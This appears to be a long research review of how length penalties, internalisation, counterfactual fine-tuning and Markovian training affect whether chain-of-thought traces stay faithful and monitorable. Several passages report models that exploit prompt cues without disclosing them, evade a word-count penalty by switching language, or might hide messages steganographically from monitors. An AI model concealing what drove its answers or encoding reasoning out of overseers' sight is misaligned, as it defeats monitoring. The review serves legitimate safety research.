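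A penalty can halve the length of responses without lowering average accuracy, though accuracy on particular benchmarks may fall. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on whole traces cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, while average accuracy over six benchmarks went from 42.3% to 42.6%. On MATH-500, the easiest of the six for this model, length fell by 68% and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.5%. On AIME 2024, length fell by half and accuracy rose by three points. The loss on MATH-500 looks like the middle row of the table, where the model gives up some right answers to save tokens. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model could still answer correctly with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy collapsed once responses became shorter than the model needed.

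*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, gives an example of careful checking that a model may stop doing. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, penalising length only when the answer was right. They then asked the original and penalised models to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, "independant". The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had considered whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. The size of the drop is uncertain because each model made only about 100 attempts. When the prompt told the penalised model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it could still do the careful work but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

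### Compressing GPT-OSS-120B

To find out whether a penalty removes mainly idle text, we need to know which parts of a trace affected the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured this in a model whose traces they had deliberately compressed, as a test case for a method of repairing them. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on science questions from GPQA. The model sampled eight responses to each question, and the penalty applied only if all eight were right:

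reward = correct − g × (length − median length) ÷ (maximum length − median length)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and g is 1 if all eight responses are right and 0 otherwise. Responses at or below the median length receive no penalty. If the median is 400 tokens and the longest response has 800, a response of 600 tokens earns 0.5 and the longest earns 0. When all eight are right, training favors some over others based only on their length.

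This condition only partly protects reasoning that the model needs. A model that answers a question directly with 90% accuracy will get all eight responses right about 43% of the time, and the penalty will still favour shorter reasoning in those cases.

Anwar and colleagues scored the traces with a method from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). A judge model rates each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

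| Benchmark | Monitorability before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The median trace on GPQA shrank from 681 tokens to 230. Monitorability scores fell on every benchmark but stayed fairly high. Anwar and colleagues call the effect on accuracy slight, but accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points. The penalty applied only to science questions that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts, but the model seems to have also shortened its reasoning on mathematics problems that required longer reasoning.

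This score is closer to a measure of sufficiency than of necessity. Anwar and colleagues measured the effect on the answer by counting "consequential spans". They let the model write a trace and noted its final answer, then cut the trace after every eighth sentence, sampled 32 continuations from each cut, and counted how many reached the same answer. The text between two neighbouring cuts is consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. A rise from 16 to 28 of the 32 continuations would qualify, but a rise from 16 to 20 would not.

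On GPQA-Diamond, compression shortened the mean trace from 70.8 sentences to 24.1. The share of traces with at least one consequential span fell from 41.9% (95% interval 34.8–49.0%) to 37.4% (30.8–43.9%). The density, meaning the share of all spans that were consequential, fell from 29.0% (24.3–33.3%) to 26.4% (21.7–31.1%). Both falls could be due to chance, since the intervals before and after compression overlap widely.

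Density stayed roughly level, as we would expect if the penalty had cut consequential and idle text in similar proportions. Even a moderate tendency to remove idle text first should have raised density noticeably. Removing only idle spans and keeping every consequential one would have raised it to about 85%, but that is too much to expect, since shortening a trace can also squeeze several useful steps into one eight-sentence span.

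The measure misses some kinds of dependence. A trace may influence the answer gradually, with no single span producing a large jump. Each continuation can also include further reasoning, so a model that would reach the same answer from any point in the trace has no consequential spans, even if it can't answer without reasoning. More than half of the traces had no such span, both before and after compression, but they may still have influenced the answer.

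### Removing the trace altogether

A length penalty taken to its limit would leave no written reasoning. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, reached that limit directly with a method called stepwise internalisation. They first fine-tuned a model on examples with full written reasoning. They then continued training while deleting the reasoning from the examples a few tokens at a time, starting at the beginning, until only the question and answer remained.

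In the paper's example, the model learns to multiply 12 by 34, with the digits of every number reversed to make the arithmetic easier. The written steps are "8 4 + 0 6 3", meaning 48 + 360, and the answer is "8 0 4", or 408. The first stage of training removes the 8, the second removes the 4, and by the sixth the model has to produce the answer directly from the question.

The model was GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and was already old in 2024. Its accuracy on multiplication was:

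| Digits in each number | With written steps | Direct answers, ordinary training | Direct answers, stepwise internalisation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

On nine-digit numbers, *d* rose from 0 to 0.99, so the incentive to write the steps almost disappeared. This also makes *d* harder to measure. Training the model only on direct answers would have given a value of 0, yet the same network could do the task internally after it had learned to write the steps and they were gradually removed.

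Internalisation worked less well on word problems. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B reached 51%, compared with 38% after ordinary training on direct answers and 68% with written steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained only three points over ordinary training and stayed 43 points below its score with written steps. On eleven-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small could not internalise all the steps, but a partly internalised version kept more than 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote out every step. A partly internalised model may well rely on the steps it still writes, but they start partway through the calculation, so a reader can't reconstruct the answer from them alone.

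Later work has partly explained why the gradual route works. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internals of a model trained this way and found that it had learned to combine digits far apart in the text. Ordinary training on answers did not encourage the model to do this.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that internalisation can work on the k-parity problem. The input is a string of values that are each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, whose positions the model has to learn. Training without intermediate steps fails on a manageable number of examples. With intermediate steps, the model can multiply the values in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one product remains. Huang and colleagues remove one level of these products from the written reasoning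 at each stage of training, and one more layer of the network learns to compute that level. Multiplying eight values this way takes three layers and three stages, whereas removing one step at a time would take seven stages. The proof uses a simplified transformer with several features designed for this problem, but it shows how a network's layers can take over computation that was previously written out.

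Some successors still use some reasoning tokens. *CIRF* (2026) trains a model to replace its written steps with a short sequence of special tokens that stand for reusable pieces of reasoning. It doesn't remove all the tokens, partly because too few may limit performance. The answer could depend heavily on these special tokens, but a person reading them might not understand them.

A length penalty in reinforcement learning might have a similar effect to stepwise internalisation, because it rewards a model that already reasons well for each step it can skip. It is unclear how often this happens. The compressed GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy, so it did not internalise all the reasoning it stopped writing.

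### Would a penalty cure idle reasoning?

The comments on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* include an early version of this debate. One commenter expected that if training penalised length aggressively, rewarded only outcomes, and covered the kind of input on which the model is later tested, it would eliminate most text that didn't help. The commenter thought a little steganography (hiding information in innocent-looking text) might appear. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably eliminate vestigial reasoning, but advised against it because it would reward the model for fitting more reasoning into fewer tokens.

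Biddulph also questioned whether a length penalty would be worthwhile. The loan model would probably end up writing no analysis, as in the top row of the table above. Its idle analysis at least gives hints, though unreliable ones, about how the model used to approach an application.

The discussion also drew on two arguments made elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI risk, wants models to ramble freely, because a model that has learned to choose its words carefully for brevity might also start choosing them to avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argues that a long trace has more room for a hidden message, because each word needs to carry only a little of it. These arguments are compatible, since a length penalty reduces how much a trace can hide but increases the reward for making each token useful.

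Much of the text produced under a length penalty may be terse but still readable. Biddulph noticed that a model in one of OpenAI's experiments had dropped words such as "the" and "is", and guessed that its traces sometimes hit the length limit and earned no reward. If so, the limit acted as a length penalty. A reader can easily restore the missing words, so this is shorthand rather than encoded reasoning. As a safeguard, Biddulph suggested paraphrasing each sentence of the trace during training, which would allow such shorthand but make it hard for the model to keep using a private code.

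### Readability under pressure

Later experiments have found that models omit reasoning more often than they encode it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to evade the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. A simple word counter would presumably miss most of the words in such a trace, since Chinese doesn't put spaces between them, but a person who reads Chinese could still follow the reasoning.

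Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using ThinkPrune, GLP and L1. They ran L1 with three target lengths, which gave 15 settings. They then added a biasing influence to new prompts and tested whether a monitor could detect from the trace that the influence had changed the answer.

When the influence was the user's opinions, short traces still revealed it. The monitorability score, g-mean², never fell by more than 0.08, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest usually began by summarising what the model knew about the user. Results differed on medical questions, where the prompt included a sentence claiming, for instance, that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but at L1's tightest target, 512 tokens, it fell by more than 0.2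 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

The traces with the lowest scores were still in plain language, but a reader would miss the reason for the answer. With the tightest target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the misleading sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but presented it as agreeing with its own clinical reasoning, in 37% of such responses compared with 11% before training.

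Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps other models predict what the model will do in a similar case, such as a patient with slightly different test results. Their score is

(accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

so a trace that raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 33%. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. The change in the score correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and much less with the change in length (0.46). With GLP, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

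Olmo3-7B's traces became a worse guide to its predictions without changing much. Before training, the model predicted diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level and in only 1% of the others. After training with L1's middle target, it still described glucose as the main factor, but it also predicted diabetes about half the time for patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of the time for those with normal levels. The model may have stopped following its traces, or the traces may have varied from one attempt to the next. Resampling the answer while keeping one trace fixed would distinguish between these explanations.

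*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that a penalty can even make traces more candid. The study gave penalised models MMLU questions with a misleading hint and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's mathematics traces, the more often its MMLU traces gave the hint as a reason. The study found no degenerate text, but it tested only small models and could not cut traces below about 15% of their original length without damaging performance. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, had found the opposite effect on candour, but it searched for keywords such as "professor", a method that also counts traces that mention the professor and then claim to ignore the advice.

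This fits with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a higher limit on response length during training lowered monitorability. It seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, but giving a model more time to think is a different change from training it to be brief. The penalised models may admit to the hint more often because that is the shortest way to justify the answer, since a false argument for a wrong option takes more words. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also admitted to the hint more often in traces of the same length. The authors estimate that the shift towards shorter traces could account for at most about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalised model, and they found no convincing explanation for the rest.

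## Fine-tuning on examples that tie the answer to the reasoning

A length penalty changes how much a model writes, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the reasoning that remains. Some researchers have tried to train that dependence directly, using fine-tuning examples that, unlike ordinary worked solutions, a model gets wrong if it ignores the reasoning.

### Why worked solutions don't force reliance

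Suppose each example has a question q, a rationale r (the written reasoning) and an answer a. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −log P(r | q) − log P(a | q, r)

The first term falls as the model gets better at writing the rationale, and the second as it gets better at predicting the answer that follows. The second term doesn't depend on where the prediction comes from. If the model can predict the answer from the question alone with probability 0.95, this term is about 0.05, and using the rationale can lower it by no more than that. If the probability is only 0.2, the term is about 1.61, so using the rationale can lower it much more. This is much the same incentive as *m* − *d* under an outcome reward. Worked solutions also pair each question with a single answer, so the model never sees a case in which the question and the reasoning suggest different answers.

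In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on human-written rationales for five-option commonsense questions. When they randomly replaced half the tokens in the model's own rationales and had it answer from the damaged text, its accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points.

Improving the worked solutions doesn't remove the problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced individual steps in correct solutions, regenerated the rest, and deleted any step whose replacement usually left the answer correct. On GSM8K, this cut the average solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. They then fine-tuned small models on 1,229 pruned solutions. Such examples teach a model to write fewer unnecessary steps, but each question is still paired with its one correct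 answer, which the model can learn to predict directly from the question.

### SCOTT: changing the rationale and the answer together

SCOTT is a method of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from text that a larger "teacher" writes. The teacher was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and the student was T5-3B.

The method first tries to make the teacher's rationales support its answers. Of 100 rationales that Wang and colleagues sampled from GPT-3, 37% did not justify the answer, and a student trained on such text learns that the two have little to do with each other. They therefore gave the teacher the correct answer and made it favour words that this answer made more likely. Leaving out the prompt and the preceding words, the score for each candidate token t is

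log P(t | q, a) + log [P(t | q, a) ÷ P(t | q, a′)]

where a′ is a wrong answer or a blank. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit. With the new score, it wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries. On yes/no questions, human judges found that 63% of the new rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

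The part that targets reliance is a second loss. The teacher receives a wrong answer, a′, as though it were correct, and writes a rationale for it, r′. The student then learns to give the wrong answer when it reads that rationale:

counterfactual loss = −log P(a′ | q, r′)

For the strawberry question, the teacher might write that gentle outdoor work eases back pain, and the student would have to answer yes. The loss on these examples covers only the answer, so the student isn't trained to write the false rationale. This loss is added to the ordinary loss on correct examples. A student that uses only the question can't get a low loss on both kinds of example, because the same question now has two answers.

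With this design, a student could answer yes/no questions correctly without reading the rationale. Wang and colleagues marked each example as "factual" or "counterfactual" to avoid confusing the student, so it could work out the answer from the question and reverse it whenever it saw the counterfactual mark. On the two benchmarks with five and eight options, this wouldn't identify which wrong answer was intended.

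The results suggest that the students did more than this. Students trained with the counterfactual loss lost more accuracy when the researchers damaged their rationales, and gained more when given better ones, than students trained without it. Their rationales also gave another model more help in predicting their answers. Overall accuracy was about the same with or without the loss. Larger students were more accurate but had less faithful rationales, which Wang and colleagues attribute to larger students being better able to answer without the rationale.

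### FRODO: measuring the effect of the reasoning, then training it

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, started from causal mediation analysis, a method that separates the effect a question has through the reasoning from the effect it has directly. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. A changed version asks about Neptune, and the answer changes from no to yes. If the model receives the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, any loss of accuracy shows the influence of the reasoning:

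indirect effect = accuracy with (q, r) − accuracy with (q, r′)

The direct effect is the corresponding difference when the question changes and the reasoning stays the same.

Paul and colleagues tested twelve models, all now old. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they altered the reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, it often identified the altered steps as wrong and solved the problem correctly, so its low score partly reflects its ability to detect errors. On GSM8K, the indirect effect was 27.5 points for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 1.4 points for the chat version. Paul and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback discourages reliance on the reasoning. However, a model could also score low because it does badly even with the original reasoning and so has little accuracy to lose.

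Their training method, FRODO, uses two models: one writes the reasoning, and the other reads it with the question and answers. GPT-3 supplied correct and counterfactual rationales for both. The writer learns by direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one:

writing loss = −log σ(f(r, q) − f(r′, q))

Here f measures how much more likely a rationale has become since the initial fine-tuning, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The answering model has three losses:

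- −log P(a | q, r), for giving the right answer after correct reasoning;
- −log P(a′ | q, r′), for giving the other answer after counterfactual reasoning;
- max(0, 1 − [h(q, r, a) − h(q, r′, a)]), where h is the network's raw score for the right answer.

The last loss trains the model to score the right answer at least one unit higher after correct reasoning than after counterfactual reasoning. The published formula has a plus sign where the minus should be, which would push the scores in the wrong direction, but the accompanying description matches the version here.

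In one of Paul and colleagues' examples, the question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The correct rationale is that the party isn't registered there and that people who live in England can't vote in the USA. The counterfactual rationale reverses both points, so a model that follows it has to answer yes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT still answered no when given it, while Llama-3-70B switched to yes.

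These are the results for T5-3B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining facts, and QuaRel, a set of questions about simple physical relationships:

| Training | Indirect effect, StrategyQA | Indirect effect, QuaRel | Accuracy, StrategyQA | Accuracy, QuaRel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 | 82.1% | 93.5% |

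Without the counterfactual loss, the indirect effect on StrategyQA fell to 34.6, so most of the gain in reliance seems to come from that loss. Some of the rise might be because FRODO also made the model more accurate, which gave it more accuracy to lose. Paul and colleagues add that rationales often contain the answer and that the ordinary fine-tuned model learned to copy it. Copying the answer would count towards the indirect effect even if the model ignored the argument for it.

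### Following the text without needing it

A 2026 successor, *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), separates two kinds of reliance that these scores combine. The researchers make three altered copies of each worked example. One keeps the question but has reasoning that leads to a different answer. The other two keep the original reasoning and answer, but one adds a misleading hint to the question and the other removes the question. As in SCOTT, the loss on altered examples covers only the answer. The full method also stops the answer from attending to the question when the model is in use, but the researchers tested the fine-tuning separately.

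The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The first three rows show how much the answer changes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| New reasoning for a different answer | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| New question, same reasoning | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| Dots in place of the reasoning | 0.042 | 0.078 |
| Accuracy | 92.2% | 94.6% |

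Even before fine-tuning, the model nearly always followed reasoning that supported a different answer. But when dots replaced the reasoning, it nearly always kept its original answer. Fine-tuning made the model slightly more likely to follow the reasoning it was given, but hardly more likely to change its answer when the reasoning was removed.

This result can be reconciled with Jia and Mu's finding that models resist planted errors on easy tasks, because the tests differ. Jia and Mu altered one step and let the model continue, so it could correct the error. Here the whole altered trace leads to a different answer, and the model only has to give that answer.

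Counterfactual examples teach a model whether to follow the question or the reasoning when they support different answers. They don't reduce *d*, the model's success rate without a reasoning trace. In normal use, the same model reads the question and writes the reasoning, so the two will rarely disagree on an easy question, and the training may have little effect there. Markovian training blocks the direct route from question to answer by hiding the question from the model when it answers.

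The reliance on reasoning that these methods produce may also not carry over to other benchmarks. When Wang, Yao and colleagues trained models with FRODO on one benchmark and tested them on another, the models averaged 0.365 on a score combining four tests of faithfulness, compared with 0.366 for models without FRODO training.

### The cost of following wrong reasoning

A model that always answers with the conclusion of its reasoning will be wrong whenever that conclusion is wrong. If 10% of its traces reach a wrong conclusion, it scores 90%. If it instead corrected half of those mistakes when answering, it would score 95%. Training it to follow false rationales could stop it from making these corrections.

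SCOTT's students lost little accuracy and FRODO's gained, but the tests in *CASE* suggest that the cost depends on the task. They applied FRODO to three newer models, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on traces meant to be faithful:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | FRODO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 92.2% | 93.6% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 96.4% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
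| DeepSeek distillation (7B), ARC-Easy | 85.6% | 89.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 45.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 52.0% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek distillation (7B), LogiQA | 26.0% | 43.2% | 41.6% |

FRODO did worse than no training on the easy science questions and about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the harder logic questions. We would expect this if following the reasoning lowers accuracy most where the model already did well by answering directly. FRODO's separate writing model may also contribute, since its mistakes pass to the answering model. Training of this kind doesn't always lower accuracy on easy questions, since the fine-tuning part of CASE raised Llama's accuracy on ARC-Easy.

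The largest loss appears in a method that also trains the model to write what comes after a false step. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact on a similar subject and let the model continue. They score the step by how much the replacement lowers the probability of the original answer:

score = log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q, altered r)

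A score of 2 means that the answer has become about 7.4 times less likely. They discard traces that score below 0.5, where the model usually ignored or corrected the false step, and above 8, where the text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on the text that follows the false step. To protect accuracy, they append the correct answer to the traces with higher scores, and vary how heavily it counts. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the results were:

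| Training | Average score per step | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline trained on final answers | 0.58 | 90% |
| LIFT, full weight on correct answers | 1.33 | 87% |
| LIFT, half weight | 1.81 | 82% |
| LIFT, no weight | 3.14 | 39% |

The drop to 39% doesn't show that following wrong reasoning does this much harm by itself, because the model also learned to write wrong reasoning. SCOTT and CASE avoid this by leaving the altered rationale out of the loss. LIFT's remedy partly works against its purpose, because training on correct answers placed after wrong reasoning teaches the model to get the answer from somewhere other than the reasoning. This may be why the dependence score falls as the weight on correct answers rises.

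Comparison with the baseline probably exaggerates LIFT's gains, because training on bare final answers strengthens the direct route from question to answer. Still, the gains extended beyond the kind of edit used in training. Cutting the trace short also lowered the probability of the answer more with LIFT than with the baseline, for all three models on all three benchmarks. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B with LIFT scored 41% on GSM8K, compared with 50% for its baseline, and the error ranges don't overlap. On StrategyQA it gained seven points.

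*Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, 2025) adds a training term that makes the answer sensitive to logical changes in the reasoning trace. The term added 8.7% to training overhead and raised a faithfulness score by up to 70 percentage points. But that score measures sensitivity to the same kind of change, so the gain mainly confirms that the model learned what the term rewards.

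### Teaching a model to report what influenced it

Verbalization fine-tuning, the method behind Turpin and colleagues' result on hints, changes what the model reports in its trace. The researchers collected cases in which a cue in the prompt had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model had not acknowledged this in its trace. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet make minimal edits to the trace the model had written when the prompt had no cue, so that it included an acknowledgment of the cue and ended with the cued answer.

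In one example, a state has barred its agencies from buying from companies that do business with Cuba, and the question is whether a federal court will strike the law down. Without a cue, the model wrote that the law interferes with federal foreign policy and chose option C. For the cued version, the researchers made the model start by answering B. The edited trace contains the words "my initial response suggested option B" and an explanation that this is influencing the analysis, and it ends with B.

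The fine-tuning used only two kinds of cue, a forced first answer and a black square beside an option. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following these and five others, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in leaked metadata. Turpin and colleagues measured

undisclosed exploits = (1 − acknowledgement rate) × rate of following the cue

After reinforcement learning, every model followed the cues more than 99% of the time, so the differences come almost entirely from how often it acknowledged them. On the five kinds of cue that the fine-tuning had not covered, the averages were:

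| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Acknowledged before | Acknowledged after | Undisclosed exploits after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

After verbalization fine-tuning, the model acknowledged cues 43% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 94%, even though the reward didn't depend on acknowledging cues, because the model already had the habit and training reinforced it. A model trained to ignore cues learned to use them again during reinforcement learning and almost never admitted it. Verbalization fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 70%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 63%, compared with 65% for the model without verbalization fine-tuning.

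When the reward covered only four of the seven kinds of cue, the model still learned to follow the other three, but less consistently. It exploited those three cues without disclosing it in 15% of responses with verbalization fine-tuning and 63% without it.

The acknowledgements became less informative during reinforcement learning. Earlier ones often included the answer the evidence favoured and the model's reason for departing from it. Later ones tended to read "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The model also used similar phrases on questions with no cue, and in one case described itself as biased towards an option it had considered first. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether such remarks were false or described real biases.

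### Reporting a cause and depending on the text

SCOTT and FRODO train a model to base its answer on its written reasoning, whereas verbalization fine-tuning trains it to report a cause of its answer in that reasoning. *Counterfactual simulation training* (2026) also changes the reasoning, rewriting it so that a reader can predict the model's answers to related questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two separate requirements for faithful reasoning. The answer must causally depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose the critical causes of the answer. A model can meet either requirement without the other.

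A student trained with SCOTT could depend on its rationale even if that rationale omits a bias affecting the answer, as happened with the loan model. The teacher was given the answer before it generated the rationale, so the student was trained on justifications of answers already chosen.

Conversely, a model can accurately report a cue while still taking its answer straight from the prompt. Turpin and colleagues note that their exploits were simple enough for the other models to carry out without using written reasoning. Later training could also remove the acknowledgement without making the exploit less successful, because the reward doesn't require it.

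To find out whether the acknowledgement affects the answer, an experimenter could keep a hint that points to C but change the acknowledgement to say the hint points to B. If the model answered B, that would show it had followed its own text. If it answered C, it had probably gone back to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues warn that when exploits are too complex to carry out without written reasoning, teaching a model to discuss them might lead it to find ones it would otherwise have missed.

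## Markovian training, which hides the question from the answer

A model fine-tuned on counterfactual examples can still answer directly from the question without using its trace. Markovian training prevents this. The model reads the question and writes a trace, then the software deletes the question and the model has to predict the answer from the trace alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) develop the method in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace. *The Markovian Thinker*, by Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), uses the same word for a different method, which saves computation by limiting how much text a model has to keep in context as it reasons.

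### Two forerunners

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues hid the question through prompting alone in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). Their model split a question into subquestions and answered each in a separate context that left out the original question. To decide whether two bands have the same number of members, for example, it would count each band's members separately and then compare the totals. Planted mistakes changed 33.6% of its final answers, compared with 9.6% for ordinary chain-of-thought. Its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary chain-of-thought.

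Most of that difference came from the subquestion format. When the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context, planted mistakes still changed 28.7% of its answers, and accuracy was 85.6%. Separating the contexts had more effect on bias. A cue such as a suggested answer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with separate contexts, 16.0 with subquestions in one context and 11.3 with an ordinary trace. The model could still answer partly from the original question, because it saw that question again when it combined the results.

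In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had the language model translate the question into a commented program and a solver, such as a Python interpreter, run it to get the answer. If there are 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arrive, the program stores both numbers and adds them. The solver never sees the question, so the program fully determines the answer. The method beat ordinary traces on nine of ten benchmarks, but it works only for questions that a program can express. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the translation step is interpretable, and a model that had already worked out the answer could write a program that just prints it. *SymbolLKG* (2026) similarly translates logic problems into solver code and returns any error messages to the model until the code runs.

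Markovian training keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, and a language model reads it.

### The reward

For each question, the model in training writes a trace, and a frozen copy of the original model writes a baseline trace. The reward is

ln π(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | baseline trace)

The first term is the log of the probability the current model assigns to the correct answer given only its own trace. The second is the same quantity for the frozen model given the baseline trace. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 = ln 6, or about 1.79. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this reward distinguishes a trace that makes the correct answer fairly likely from one that makes it nearly certain.

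The second term adjusts for difficulty. If the original model already answers a question well from its own trace, the reward for that question can't be very high.

### One training step

In one GSM8K question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. In the published example, the frozen model sets up the equation 10x = 120 in its trace but never solves it. In its trace, the trained model divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120, and finds that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more.

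Suppose the model samples four traces for this question, and they give probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the correct answer. With a baseline of 0.1, the rewards are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Standardising them as in GRPO gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four traces share one baseline, the second term of the reward cancels out, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. The term affects the advantages only when a batch mixes questions or baselines.

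In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed number from a grader. Here the network in training computes part of the reward itself, so an update can raise the expected reward in two ways. Writing u for the probability that the model produces a given trace, the gradient is the average over traces of

reward × ∇ ln u(trace | question) + ∇ ln π(answer | trace)

This follows from the product rule, since the probability of writing a trace and its reward both depend on the same weights. The first term is the usual policy gradient, with the advantage in place of the raw reward, and it makes good traces more likely. The second term makes the correct answer more likely after whatever trace the model wrote, good or bad. It works like the answer half of supervised fine-tuning with the question removed.

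A penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages drift from the original model. It grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the model's traces of

ln u(trace | question) − ln u′(trace | question)

where u′ is the frozen model's probability of writing the same trace. Without this penalty, the reward would favour any text that made the answer likely, however strange.

### Accuracy with the question hidden

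Viteri and colleagues mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B, with traces of 50 to 150 tokens depending on the task. For comparison, they trained an unrestricted version that could also see the question when it answered. The five tasks were GSM8K, MMLU, difficult science questions (ARC-Challenge), short arithmetic word problems (SVAMP), and sums of fifteen numbers below 100.

| Task | Before training | Unrestricted | Markovian | Difference |
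|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | −6.2 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | −13.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | +1.3 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | −1.0 |
| Fifteen-number sums | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | +1.0 |
| Mean | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% | −3.6 |

The average gap of 3 to 4 points that Viteri and colleagues emphasise combines three tasks with no clear difference and two with real losses. On MMLU, the Markovian model gained only 72% as much as the unrestricted model. The 13-point loss is far outside the error ranges of about 2.5 points either way.

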